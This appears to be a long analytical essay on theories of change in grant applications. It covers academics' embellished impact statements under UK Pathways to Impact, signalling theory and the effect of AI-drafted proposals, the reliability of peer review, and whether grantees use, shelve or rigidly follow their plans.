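Britain's research councils, which fund academic research with public money, introduced Pathways to Impact in 2009. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants had to submit a two-page plan for engaging people and bringing about change outside academia. They also wrote a separate Impact Summary of up to 4,000 characters, naming who would benefit and how. Together, these documents amounted to a theory of change for a research project, with more space for beneficiaries and activities than for assumptions.

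Every applicant had to write about impact, including those in pure mathematics or literary theory. The councils maintained that impact was secondary to the quality of the research. Applicants who saw no route to impact could use the two pages to explain why, but the guidance treated such cases as rare and required a full justification. *Selling Impact* (2016) describes applicants as, "perhaps more realistically", speculating about impact rather than specifying it.

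Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics about these statements for *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2016). Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘regularly lie to get research grants’* (2016) adds that they were senior staff at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia, where the national research council asked for a short impact statement. They came from the arts, social sciences, life sciences and physical sciences, and all had written impact statements, while some had also reviewed them.

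Many applicants described their own statements with contempt, calling them "charades", "illusions" and "made up stories". *Impact sensationalism*, a blog post on the findings (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016), quotes a British professor on a claim in an application: "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." An Australian professor said that academics who refused to embellish would be in trouble with their head of department. Others objected that nobody can know at the start of a project what it will lead to.

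The embellishment was worst where a practical use was hard to see. "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies," said another British professor. *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, the two researchers' article for The Conversation, gives a hypothetical example. Someone studying a fundamental aspect of human functioning might be tempted to promise that the work would make the public happier, though any such link would be far more complicated. But an Australian lecturer called embellishment imagination and said it was "not telling lies".

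In these interviews, some experienced applicants described writing things they did not believe as a normal part of getting a grant. The interviews don't show how often academics lied, because the sample was only fifty people at two universities and nobody compared their statements with what their research later achieved. Chubb and Watermeyer complained that headlines had exaggerated their findings. Interviewees disagreed about whether embellishing worked. Some said that impact had not been a deciding factor when they assessed applications, and others said it had, so an applicant who doesn't know which kind of reviewer will read the form has good reason to embellish.

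In December 2019, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the councils, decided to scrap both documents. Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact* reported the decision from an internal memo, which described it as a way to reduce bureaucracy. UKRI announced the change in January 2020, and from 1 March applicants no longer had to submit either document. The University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals* reported another explanation from UKRI, that the documents had been of little benefit when it made funding decisions. If that is right, academics had spent more than a decade embellishing a document that seldom affected which applications were funded.

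The University of Cambridge (2020) told its researchers that UKRI still assessed impact and that they should now address it in the Case for Support, the part of the application that argues for the research. Individual funding calls came with their own guidance in place of the common form. UKRI also planned to pilot a simpler process that would begin with an anonymous Case for Support. An adviser at the University of Oxford told applicants to throw away their "boiler plates", which suggests that some had been reusing standard text. But Durham University's *Impact Statements* still tells applicants to identify the social and economic impact of their planned research and the methods they will use.

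One clear advantage of the new arrangement is that applicants must explain the research and its uses in the same document, which makes it harder to leave the uses until last or have somebody else write about them. Applicants have the same incentive to exaggerate as before, because they still compete for the money and impact still counts.

### Does asking for a theory of change add to the exaggeration?

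Funders can reply that people exaggerate whenever they compete for money, whatever the application form looks like. Chubb and Watermeyer partly agree, saying that anyone pitching for funds is selling something. Abolishing theories of change would not abolish hype, since it has also spread in academic journals, where authors compete for space without having to supply an impact plan. The Publication Plan's *Hype in research* (2023) reports that the use of words such as "novel", "innovative" and "unprecedented" rose ninefold between 1974 and 2014 in journals indexed by PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Social Science Space's *Hype Terms In Research* (2023) reports that the editor of a cell biology journal was complaining about the spread of such "drama words" in 2014.

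The funders still bear some responsibility despite this comparison, because requiring an answer from everyone produces claims that competition alone would not have produced. A chemist who calls a result "unprecedented" is overselling something that exists, whereas a literary theorist who has to say who outside universities will benefit from a project may have no opinion, and would have claimed nothing if nobody had asked. The councils made this worse by treating "there is no obvious route" as an exception that applicants had to justify in full.

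That is an argument against compulsory forecasts of impact. It is less clear that setting out the forecast as a chain of steps does further harm. British applicants had to fill two pages and a summary, and Australians only a short statement, but Chubb and Watermeyer heard similar confessions in both countries. If the longer format were the main cause, we would expect the British confessions to have been noticeably worse. This is only weak evidence, because the study covered one university in each country. The experience of the Asia Foundation's Philippines office also suggests that who will read the document matters more than its layout. Its staff used a theory of change that they did not have to publish, and found it helpful for clarifying their ideas.

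Having to set out a chain of steps could even restrain exaggeration. One donor told Bakewell and Garbutt that the logframe cut down on "waffle", and it is harder to keep a promise vague when the writer has to say what happens between the project and the promised result. But each extra step is another claim. A researcher who hopes that a project "may be of use to teachers" might have to add that an exam board will adopt the findings, that schools will buy new materials and that lessons will change. These additions make the proposal look better informed, though the researcher knows no more than before.

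The abolition of Pathways to Impact would allow a better test. Someone could count the non-academic benefits promised by researchers who applied to the councils both before and after March 2020, then check some years later how many had appeared. Applications by the same researchers to a funder whose questions had not changed would show how much of any difference had other causes. If the promises became fewer and more accurate without the separate form, the form was adding to the exaggeration. If they moved into the Case for Support instead, the funders' defence would look much stronger.

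Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, defended the system by saying that a few proposals had gone too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers have a sharp sense of what is plausible. Because those reviewers are often applicants in other rounds, they know how people write these statements. This may help them discount inflated claims, or it may lead them to mark down an applicant who makes none.

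## What a reviewer can learn from the document, including when AI drafted it

A reviewer usually wants to know whether the applicant has thought the project through, which a theory of change cannot show directly. The document is still good evidence of this if people who have done the thinking can write it with much less effort than people who have not. Economists call such evidence a signal. Michael Spence described the mechanism in 1973 for job applicants, who can show an ability that employers cannot observe by getting a qualification that is harder for less able people to earn.

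### When a good document identifies the planners

Suppose that some applicants plan their projects and others do not. A convincing document costs a planner c_p to produce and a non-planner c_n. It raises the chance of funding by Δp, and the grant is worth G. On average an applicant gains Δp × G by submitting a convincing document, and will write one if it costs less than that. So the document separates the two groups only if

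> c_p < Δp × G < c_n

Suppose, with invented figures, that a grant is worth $100,000 and a good document raises the chance of getting it by 15 percentage points, for an expected gain of $15,000. Applicants who have planned their work only need to write down their reasoning, which costs $1,000 in staff time. Those who haven't would have to build a plausible chain from scratch, which would cost $20,000, more than the expected gain. Only planners therefore submit good documents, so a reviewer who sees one knows it came from a planner, even if only 30% of applicants plan.

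If AI drafting cuts the non-planner's cost to $200, both groups submit good documents. A reviewer who believed beforehand that 30% of applicants are planners still believes this after reading, however impressive the documents are.

Even before AI, hired help could break the condition. If a freelance fundraiser charges $3,000 and half of the non-planners hire one, then out of 100 applicants, 30 planners and 35 non-planners submit good documents, so a given good document has a 46% chance of coming from a planner. Large grants break the condition too, because the expected gain from a $1 million grant is $150,000, and a non-planner would willingly spend $20,000 to get it. This is a problem for the funder only if the money buys the appearance of planning rather than real planning.

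The example is simplified. Real applicants plan to different degrees, and reviewers misjudge what they read. Applicants must spend the grant on the project, so it is worth less to them than its face value. Δp would also change, because reviewers who notice that everyone submits a good document should give it less weight, though an applicant who left it out might still look careless. Funders also care about more than planning, since an applicant who plans can still be wrong, or can write an honest theory of change and never consult it again.

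Evidence from hiring shows how a written signal can lose its value when AI makes it easy to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short tasks with a price and a written proposal. They rated how closely each proposal fitted the job and used click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, came into wide use, a proposal tailored one standard deviation more closely to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once LLMs had spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers would pay much less for it.

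In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site around April 2023, when it gave some paying members a tool that wrote proposals for them. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, so people who still did the work themselves got less credit for it. Employers turned to workers' reputation scores instead.

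It is less clear how much harm this did. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the first five months. Galdin and Silbert estimate a larger loss, with employers hiring the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but they simulated a market where written proposals carry no information. Grant reviewers may adjust more slowly than these employers did, because employers learn within weeks whether the work was good, while reviewers may wait years or never find out.

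### How far reviewers agree, and what their scores predict

A document would be of limited use if two reviewers drew different conclusions from it, even if only planners could write it. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, three of them charitable. It calculates the share of variation in scores that came from differences between applications rather than from who reviewed them. For a single reviewer, that share ranged from 18% at the Foundation Dam to 29% at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Averaging scores from the three to five reviewers who typically assessed each application raised it to between 50% and 65%. The Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application to reach 75%, which researchers often treat as good, and the Foundation Dam would need fourteen. Reviewers chosen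 for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

British data look similar. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) uses scores for 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.24 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. Panel members' scores correlated at 0.38, but they had seen the reviewers' scores before giving their own.

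However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts who assessed proposals for the European Union's research fellowships and training grants, and suggested that this might be partly because the proposals were of high quality. When reviewers give almost every proposal high marks, they can agree closely without helping anyone choose between the proposals.

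Reviewers seem better at spotting bad proposals than at ranking good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications and 33–35% of the time for the best. The gap is partly because a much narrower range of scores counted as fundable. Still, the result fits the idea that a theory of change helps a reviewer notice a missing step more than it helps them choose between two theories with no steps missing.

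How well review scores predict a grant's results depends on which applications are compared. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined the 102,740 of these grants that had scored in the top 20%, the range in which NIH now makes most of its decisions. Among them, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If a heavily cited grant were paired with a lightly cited one, the heavily cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter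 and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations for 227 projects funded by another organization.

All three analyses leave out the applications that reviewers turned down. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at NIH, argued in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that this omission undermines any test of whether scores predict results. Funded grants cover a narrow range of scores, the few with weak scores are unusual cases, and NIH gets applicants to fix problems after the review. Even if reviewers were good at rejecting hopeless projects, the data on funded grants would barely show it.

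Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoids the problem by using 10,625 papers that a computer science conference had rejected but that anyone could later look up. Choosing among them by average reviewer score selected papers with more citations than a lottery would have. The scores were therefore somewhat informative, although these reviewers were reading finished work, which should be easier to judge than a plan. Wang also describes a natural experiment at the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, where stimulus money paid for 165 grants that had missed the cut-off. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants that had made it.

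None of these studies tests the theory of change, or even a section on impact, separately from the rest of the proposal. Citations would also be a poor test of a charity's theory about vaccination or reading. Thelwall and colleagues come closest to testing separate sections, though unintentionally. They had the full set of human scores but could give their AI models only the parts of each application headed "vision" and "approach". They used modest models that could run offline, and the best one's scores correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 correlation between reviewers. Those two sections may contain most of what reviewers agree about, or people and models may both respond to polished writing. A funder could learn more by hiding the theory of change from half of its reviewers and checking whether their scores predicted results less well than the other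 half's.

### Applications since ChatGPT

Funders are receiving many more applications. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), gives figures from 12 research funders in six countries that work with the institute. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 they were 57% above the 2022 level. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who published the figures in Nature, think AI played a significant part but cannot yet say how large. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reports success rates as low as 2% in some EU calls and also points to causes besides AI. Parker says in *AI and the future of funding applications* that many charitable funders in Britain are receiving more applications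 too, but gives no count.

The applications also look better. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5% of proposals for the Marie Curie postdoctoral fellowships now fall below the quality threshold, down from about 20%. They argue that, because of AI, a proposal's form no longer reflects its scientific substance. Their evidence is mostly that the drop coincided with the spread of AI, and stronger applicants may also have entered. If they are right, the effect on panels is worse than the percentages suggest, because weak proposals are the ones reviewers can agree about.

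Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, had rarer data that included rejected proposals. Two American universities gave them about 4,100 applications to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF). They estimated AI use from the wording of each abstract and compared proposals by the same researcher. At NIH, high AI use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than low AI use. At NSF, they detected no difference.

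Proposals with more AI involvement were also closer to what the agency had funded the year before. The similarity was probably not only stylistic, since rewriting old abstracts with an LLM barely changed how distinctive they were. But researchers may use AI more for their safer projects, which would produce the same pattern, so these figures do not show that AI drafting wins grants. They do give some reason to doubt that NIH reviewers were marking AI-assisted proposals down.

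Funders mostly hold applicants responsible for applications drafted with AI. Qian and colleagues report that since July 2025 NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work, while NSF holds researchers responsible for accuracy and encourages them to disclose AI use. According to Granted's *AI drafted proposals win more NIH funding*, a post from a company that sells AI tools to grant writers, NIH also limited each scientist to six applications a year. DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026), from an initiative to reform research assessment, reports that most research funders forbid reviewers to put any part of an application into an AI system, to protect confidentiality. Germany's main research funder is instead considering guidance on how reviewers can do this safely.

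Rees and Wilsdon call bans on applicants using AI "impossible to enforce", according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Attempts to detect AI use support their view. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words and phrases that LLMs overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts and found them 27% to 54% more common after ChatGPT's release, depending on the agency. At two of the three agencies, the rate has since fallen well below its peak. Researchers may have cut back on AI, or newer models may use fewer of these words, and word counts can't show which. In Candid's *Funders insights on AI generated grant application proposals*, 57% of the American foundations surveyed did not know whether they had received an AI-generated application, and only 10% said they accepted them. Mika (2025), in *Will foundations soon use AI to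 screen grant applications*, dates that survey to 2024, so practice has probably changed since.

Some funders are changing how they select proposals. Thelwall and colleagues report that La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses LLMs to identify applications that are unlikely to succeed, then has a person quickly check them before it rejects them. NSF has proposed trials of a "golden ticket", which would let one reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. Wang's results cast doubt on that idea, because picking rejected papers that one reviewer especially liked worked about as well as picking them by lottery. Rees and Wilsdon want funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the researchers and their previous work.

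### Does AI drafting hide the planners or help them?

In 2023, Elizabeth van Nostrand, a researcher who had applied to several AI safety funders, complained in *Grant applications and grand narratives* that their "path to impact" question seemed to demand a grand story from people with modest projects. One commenter had used ChatGPT to phrase the vision for a database website, after researching the subject for almost a year and finding the software easier to write than the mission statement. Van Nostrand was glad this had worked but thought it risky for applicants in general, fearing that ChatGPT creates the appearance of a real understanding of how a project would work where none exists. The commenter replied that asking ChatGPT to express a vision is different from asking it to invent one.

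The distinction is sound, but a reviewer cannot use it. In the terms of the earlier example, the commenter was a planner with an unusually high c_p, which ChatGPT lowered. ChatGPT also makes the document easier to write for someone with no plan, so the two documents look alike.

The commenter's case does support a good reply to van Nostrand, that fluent writers had an unfair advantage all along. Some of the aid workers in Bakewell and Garbutt's study relied on a "translator" in the office, and small organisations in poor countries often have nobody to do that job. Cui and colleagues found that the AI tool on Freelancer.com improved tailoring most for workers who had previously tailored their proposals least. Rybiński (2025) used ChatGPT to draft four grant proposals and hoped it would ease biases against under-represented groups, but four proposals are too few to show whether it does.

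How much this fairness worsens the funder's choice of grantees depends on whether good writing used to go with good planning. In the invented example of 100 applicants, suppose that 10 of the 30 planners write so slowly in the funder's language that a convincing document would cost them more than the $15,000 it is worth. Without AI, a funder with 20 grants gives them all to the other 20 planners. With AI, the 10 get the same chance as everyone else, but all 100 documents are equally good, so only about 6 of the 20 grants go to planners. If good documents had come from whoever was fluent or could afford a fundraiser, whether or not they had planned, about 6 of the 20 grants would have gone to planners before AI as well, and AI would make the process fairer without reducing that number.

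Galdin and Silbert estimated that, before LLMs, the quality of a proposal on Freelancer.com had a correlation of 0.55 with the worker's ability, so good writing was some evidence of ability in that market. Nobody has estimated this correlation for theories of change, but the use of fundraisers and "translators" in aid suggests that it would be lower. Funders who respond to AI drafting by relying on track record, as employers on Freelancer.com did, would favour established applicants. A newcomer with a good plan and poor English could then lose the chance that AI had given them.

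## What happens to the document after the grant is made

Once the money arrives, staff can shelve the theory of change, use it to make decisions, or follow it too closely. The Saturday reading charity described earlier shelved its theory, but could have used it to decide to start lending books. If the charity had promised its funder 500 home-reading diaries, and the last payment had depended on that number, staff might have followed the theory too closely and kept handing out diaries to families with nothing to read. Critics who say that the work goes on unchanged are considering only theories that get shelved.

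### How many organisations revise theirs

Innovation Network, an evaluation consultancy, surveyed American nonprofits for its *State of Evaluation 2016*. Of the respondents, 58% had a logic model or theory of change, and 44% had created or revised one in the past year. The figures in *State of Evaluation 2012* were almost the same, at 60% and 41%. In the 2016 survey, 56% of organisations with budgets of at least $5 million had created or revised one in the past year, compared with 35% of those with budgets under $500,000.

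Together, the 2016 figures imply that about three-quarters of organisations with a document had written or revised it recently. This may overstate how much the documents are used, because a first draft written for a grant application counted the same as a revision made because an assumption had failed. A charity that copied last year's theory into a new form and changed two sentences could truthfully have answered yes. In the 2012 survey, about a quarter of organisations with logic models had developed them only after the programme had started.

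The sample probably also makes nonprofits look more engaged with evaluation than they are. Innovation Network emailed 37,440 organisations in 2016 and received 1,125 responses, a response rate of 3%, or about 8% excluding invitations that bounced or were never opened. People who finish a survey about evaluation are likely to care about it more than those who don't, and the smallest organisations were under-represented. The figures are also ten years old. They are better evidence that many nonprofits work on these documents every year than that anyone uses them.

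### Shelved plans

Bromley and colleagues addressed the question more directly by asking charity leaders what had become of their strategic plans. They drew a random sample of 200 charities from the 7,106 operating in the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed the leader of each, usually for 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Most of the charities were small, and about half had annual budgets below $200,000. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, and 80 of their leaders said enough for the researchers to classify what had happened to it.

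The 24 shelved plans mentioned earlier made up 30% of these. At 49 organisations, or 61%, planning had become a regular part of the work. The head of one youth group compared it to painting the Golden Gate Bridge, because they never finished. A soup kitchen used its planning to ask whether the community still needed it. Planning changed how people at the 49 organisations worked, but the researchers stress that leaders had no firm way of knowing whether it helped them achieve their mission.

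Some of the shelved plans had never been meant for use. The director of a centre for minority teenagers updated its plan once a year, mostly alone, and said, "I think it's helpful because it's what other people want." Others were meant for use but failed for lack of follow-up or money. One plan was full of numbers that nobody measured, and a choral group's plan failed when the economy turned down.

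Short-term reasons for planning, such as a funder's request, did not predict whether it became routine. Planning was more likely to become routine when the director also wanted the plan as a management tool, as in 11 of the 49 organisations where it became routine and one of the 24 where it did not. The organisations where planning became routine were also more likely to plan regularly (69% against 38%) and less likely to have a new director (31% against 50%). A new director who planned without involving the staff was one of the two main combinations of factors behind shelved plans.

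All this evidence comes from directors, who have some reason to exaggerate how much they use a plan. Two coders reading the same interviews also agreed only 74% of the time on what had happened to the plan. Still, the study gives the best available reason to doubt that nearly every plan written for a funder goes unused. *Managing the Magic*, a study of 175 charities in the same area, found that what organisations did internally could differ from the commitments on their websites, so a funder would have trouble telling from public statements which plans were in use.

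Foundations neglect their own plans as well. Patrizi and Heid Thompson (2010), in *Beyond the Veneer of Strategic Philanthropy*, drew on interviews with senior foundation staff, their own consulting work, and a three-day meeting in 2008 with people from 28 foundations, including Gates, Rockefeller and Packard. The papers these foundations prepared for their boards contained theories of change, strategy documents and performance measures. But after the first round of grants, staff tended to move on to the next round or the next strategy. One said, "For us, strategy is a piece of paper." At another foundation, programme officers could not tell an executive how much money had gone into each strategy. The foundation then sorted its grants by strategy and found that 55% belonged to no strategy.

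That figure comes from a single foundation, and some of those grants may have been good ideas that the strategy's authors had not thought of. Patrizi and Heid Thompson also advise foundations on strategy, so they have an interest in finding that foundations do it badly. But the staff they quote were admitting their own failures, which makes them more credible. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations, likewise found that some decision makers, whom it called "charitable bankers", used no strategy and considered each request by itself.

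Foundations do not have to win grants, so applicants' need for money cannot be the only cause of this kind of neglect. Foundation staff do have to satisfy a board, which may have a similar effect. They are also short of time. Leaders told Patrizi and Heid Thompson that programme officers were too busy preparing the next grants to learn from the current ones. Patrizi and Heid Thompson also surveyed foundations, whose weakest area of learning was collecting and using information about grants after awarding them. A programme officer who cannot say which strategy a grant belongs to is unlikely to notice that the grantee has abandoned its theory of change.

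### Using a theory to turn things down

Some theories of change affect decisions without directing the work. In *The Hidden Life of Theories of Change*, Ho, van Wessel and Tamas studied one in the Citizen Agency Consortium, which the Dutch foreign ministry funded from 2016 to 2020. The consortium consisted of Hivos, a Dutch development organisation; IIED, which does research on environment and development; and Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression. The researchers focused on one programme, which did advocacy and trained advocates in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They read documents on how it began and developed, and held 13 in-depth interviews with advocates and managers.

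Hivos's global office led the writing of a general theory of change early in the programme, and national offices adapted it with their local partners. The long-term goals were largely fixed, but partners could negotiate the steps towards them. A national manager explained that partners were supposed to add things "that they were capable of doing". This comes close to retrofitting, but it was also a sensible way to correct a plan from a distant head office, which some partners had found incomprehensible or unworkable.

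Partners then used the adapted version to divide the work. In one country, each of the five partners took responsibility for one or two "pathways" (sequences of steps towards a goal). Managers referred to the document to keep everyone's objectives consistent, and sometimes to check progress.

The advocates did not use the theory of change to decide what to do each day. Much of their work depended on openings that nobody could schedule, such as a chance meeting or a sign of interest from an official. They judged these openings using personal contacts, experience that several called "gut feeling", and the team's enthusiasm. Little of this appeared in the document, and they left some of it out on purpose because, as several put it, "nobody wants to share their networks". They learned as they went, by checking facts quickly and trying out ideas on trusted allies, but one interviewee said this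 was different from "really going back to the formal assumption that we wrote down".

They did use the theory to check whether there was a strong reason not to take up an opportunity. One advocate described seeing openings every day and wanting to jump on them, and said the theory helped to decide whether "this fits in or not". Suppose an advocate for clean energy is invited to join a popular campaign about school meals. The theory of change doesn't help persuade the energy minister, but it gives the advocate a reason to decline the invitation.

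The document is more than a ritual, because without it the advocates would presumably have taken up some opportunities that they turned down, and the partners would have needed another way to divide the work. But the advocates did not use it as a plan, which would have meant using it to decide what to do next and changing it when an assumption failed. They chose their next step by other means and seldom went back to the written assumptions. Ho and colleagues compare such a programme, partway through, to an Emmental cheese: advocates have ignored some pathways, are experimenting in other places, and have already achieved some things beyond the original ambitions.

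The advocates used the goals and the division of labour most. A page listing the goals, with a partner's name beside each, might have conveyed both just as well. They used the reasoning about why one step should lead to another much less.

Ho and colleagues take a more favourable view. They think that returning to the document from time to time helped groups of advocates question their assumptions and coordinate their efforts. They also value its looseness, because a loose document met the donor's formal requirements while leaving advocates free to do things that had to stay "under the radar". This is a form of decoupling, and probably a useful one here, because an advocate who wrote down which official was privately sympathetic might lose that official's trust.

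Their study was part of the programme's own end-of-term evaluation, and Ho worked for Hivos, though the other two researchers were at Wageningen University. Interviewees may have been reluctant to call a method useless when their employer or funder had promoted it. But the researchers do report partners' frustration and warn that a theory of change can become a "rite of passage" on the way to funding.

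A bigger problem is that nobody counted the opportunities advocates turned down. Checking opportunities against the theory matters only if some are rejected, and goals broad enough to cover three continents may exclude very little. A short log of the attractive opportunities advocates declined, with their reasons, would show how much the theory constrained them.

Interviewees at every level wanted a simple theory, so that they could adapt it and react quickly. Ho and colleagues believe that donors' reviewers prefer a highly detailed one. If so, the detail that helps win the grant probably makes the theory harder to adapt afterwards.

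### Plans obeyed too closely

The logframe has a longer record of this problem than the theory of change. Gasper (2000), in *Logical Frameworks*, reviewed about thirty years of its use by aid agencies, drawing on the agencies' own assessments, other research and interviews. The review describes a danger called "lock-frame", in which people complete the matrix and then never update it. Staff may leave a matrix unchanged because they are following it or because they have forgotten it, so one has to look at what they are doing to tell which.

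The clearest case of obedience comes from GTZ, the German government's agency for technical cooperation, which had tried hard to prevent mindless form-filling. Around 1980 it began developing a method called ZOPP, after its German initials. Before anyone completed a matrix, the people involved in a project were meant to meet in workshops, map the causes of the problem, turn these into objectives and compare courses of action. Many users said that ZOPP often improved planning. But GTZ long held the first and most important workshop internally, and staff often skipped the analysis of who would be affected or did not use the results.

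The matrices that came out of these workshops then became hard to change. GTZ's 1996 guidelines acknowledged that people saw them as "a rigid directive". Staff were afraid of seeming to admit a mistake and felt bound by what they had agreed with their partners. Changing a plan also meant asking superiors for new approvals and facing new appraisal missions. A project manager who noticed a false assumption could therefore avoid a lot of work and some embarrassment by keeping the plan, even if changing it would have done some good.

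Gasper explains why a distrustful funder tends to hold staff to the activities and outputs in the plan, even though these are what staff most need to change as they learn. Inputs, activities and immediate outputs are often easier to agree on than larger aims, and it is hard to show whether a project achieved those aims, so the funder enforces what it can count.

The choice of indicator can affect how free staff are to change what they offer. One project supporting craftspeople had to report how many of them had taken courses and how many groups had received loans, which pushed its staff to keep supplying courses and loans. Another indicator required that the craftspeople themselves propose at least 60% of the support activities. Staff still had a target to meet, but they could change the activities.

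Gasper does not estimate how often plans become fixed, and deliberately emphasises problems to balance the agencies' enthusiastic manuals. The German evidence is persuasive because much of it comes from GTZ and people close to it. Evidence from aid recipients is scarcer, as Gasper also complains.

Martinez did fieldwork on NGOs in Guatemala and El Salvador. *The Logical Framework Approach in Non-governmental Organizations* (Martinez, 2011) found that the logframe had become part of NGOs' budgets and strategic targets. Staff were continually preoccupied with administrative requirements, and their activist politics suffered. This was a serious loss for the organisations whose purpose was activism. The groups in *Accounting for International Development Non-Governmental Organizations (NGOs)* (Martinez, 2014) included rights-based and volunteer organisations as well as more conventional development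 NGOs.

*Assembling performance measurement through engagement* (Martinez and Cooper, 2019) shows that funders asked for budgets, operational plans and strategic plans as well as a logframe. Numbered and labelled boxes showed staff where to enter a total from one page on another, and staff copied information from form to form. Each addition was meant to fix a shortcoming in the existing system.

Suppose an NGO's logframe promises ten workshops on land rights, which also have dates in its operational plan and costs in its budget. After six workshops, the villagers say that they understand their rights and need a lawyer. If the NGO had only a logframe, it could edit that to replace the last four workshops with a lawyer. Because it also has the plan and the budget, it has to change the schedule, move money between budget lines and explain why it will miss its target. Staff who are short of time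 might well run the last four workshops anyway.

NGOs also found ways to work around the system or benefit from it. Some used the linked forms selectively for their own purposes, such as becoming more efficient. Others passed money and political support to groups that were not eligible for funding.

Fieldwork can show how this happened in the organisations Martinez visited, but not how common it is elsewhere. Martinez and Cooper also did not study what funders did with the information. Patrizi and Heid Thompson say that many grantees' reports to foundations go unread. If the same was true of these funders, NGO staff were giving up time they could have spent on activism to produce records that few people read.

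### What decides which outcome occurs

The cases from Germany and Central America contradict the claim that work goes on unchanged whatever the document contains. Staff who are locked into a plan can look from outside like staff who have shelved it, because both carry on after an assumption has failed. But only the locked-in staff would have changed course if there had been no plan. In Guatemala and El Salvador, filling in the forms also took NGOs' attention away from other work, which could happen even if nobody believed in the logframe.

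Both criticisms can be true of one organisation, because staff can treat parts of a theory of change differently. Gasper found that people gave the assumptions only superficial attention, while funders froze the activities and outputs. An NGO may therefore ignore the reasoning in its theory of change but carry out the listed activities exactly. A researcher who asked its staff about the assumptions would conclude that the document was a ritual, while an auditor who compared the activities with the budget would conclude that the NGO was following its plan. This may be the worst combination, because staff are bound by the plan but have stopped asking whether it makes sense.

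What happens to the document seems to depend most on whether the funder checks the work against it and how hard the funder makes it for the grantee to make a change. The cases suggest roughly the following pattern, though none of the studies tested it.

| | Changes are easy | Changes are costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Funder checks the work** | Staff have a reason to keep the document current and use it | Staff keep to the plan even when it is wrong |
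| **Funder seldom checks** | Use depends on whether staff find the document helpful | Staff shelve the document and work from their own ideas |

The Citizen Agency Consortium was closest to the top left. Its managers held partners to the long-term goals but let them negotiate the steps. GTZ's projects were in the top right. The bottom right helps to explain what Gasper calls "double book-keeping", in which some NGOs in poorer countries keep one set of goals for themselves and other sets for their funders. This protects the work from a bad plan, but the funder learns nothing from the changes.

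Changing a theory of change can be risky for a grantee even if the funder's rules permit it, because the grantee may have to admit that something failed. In Innovation Network's 2012 survey, only 37% of respondents agreed that funders accept failure as an opportunity to learn. In 2016, 15% said that funders often do and 54% said that they sometimes do. The answer options differed, so it is hard to tell whether funders had become more tolerant, but the 2016 answers still give a charity little assurance that its funder will respond well if it reports that its main assumption was wrong.

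How closely a grantee should follow its plan also depends on the kind of work. A builder with a proven design and a reliable supply of materials should follow the plan closely, and doing so isn't lock-in. Gasper contrasts building houses with strengthening communities, where planners know much less about what will work and conditions vary from place to place. Advocacy is even harder to plan because other people react to what the advocate does. A funder that holds all its grantees to the same standard for following their plans will probably be too strict with some or too lax with others.

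The findings from San Francisco are more relevant when the funder leaves the choice to the grantee. Plans there tended to last when a wide group had helped to write them and, in some organisations, when the director wanted to use them to manage. A funder can encourage both but cannot easily require them. For example, an applicant told to involve its staff could meet the requirement by holding a single meeting.

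A funder that finds its grantees have shelved their documents may respond by monitoring them more closely. If changes are still hard to make, closer monitoring would only move grantees from neglect (the bottom right of the table) to lock-in (the top right). The funder would also need to make changes easier, for example by accepting a one-paragraph explanation in place of a new approval. GTZ moved in this direction in 1996 and 1997, when it relaunched ZOPP as one optional tool among many. It also considered fixing only the strategic goals and a spending ceiling at the start, and leaving as much as possible of the rest for the partners to work out during the project. In 2000, Gasper thought it was still too early to tell how well the new approach worked, because the weaknesses of earlier versions had taken a dozen years or more to become clear.

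## What AI safety funders ask for and how they use the answers

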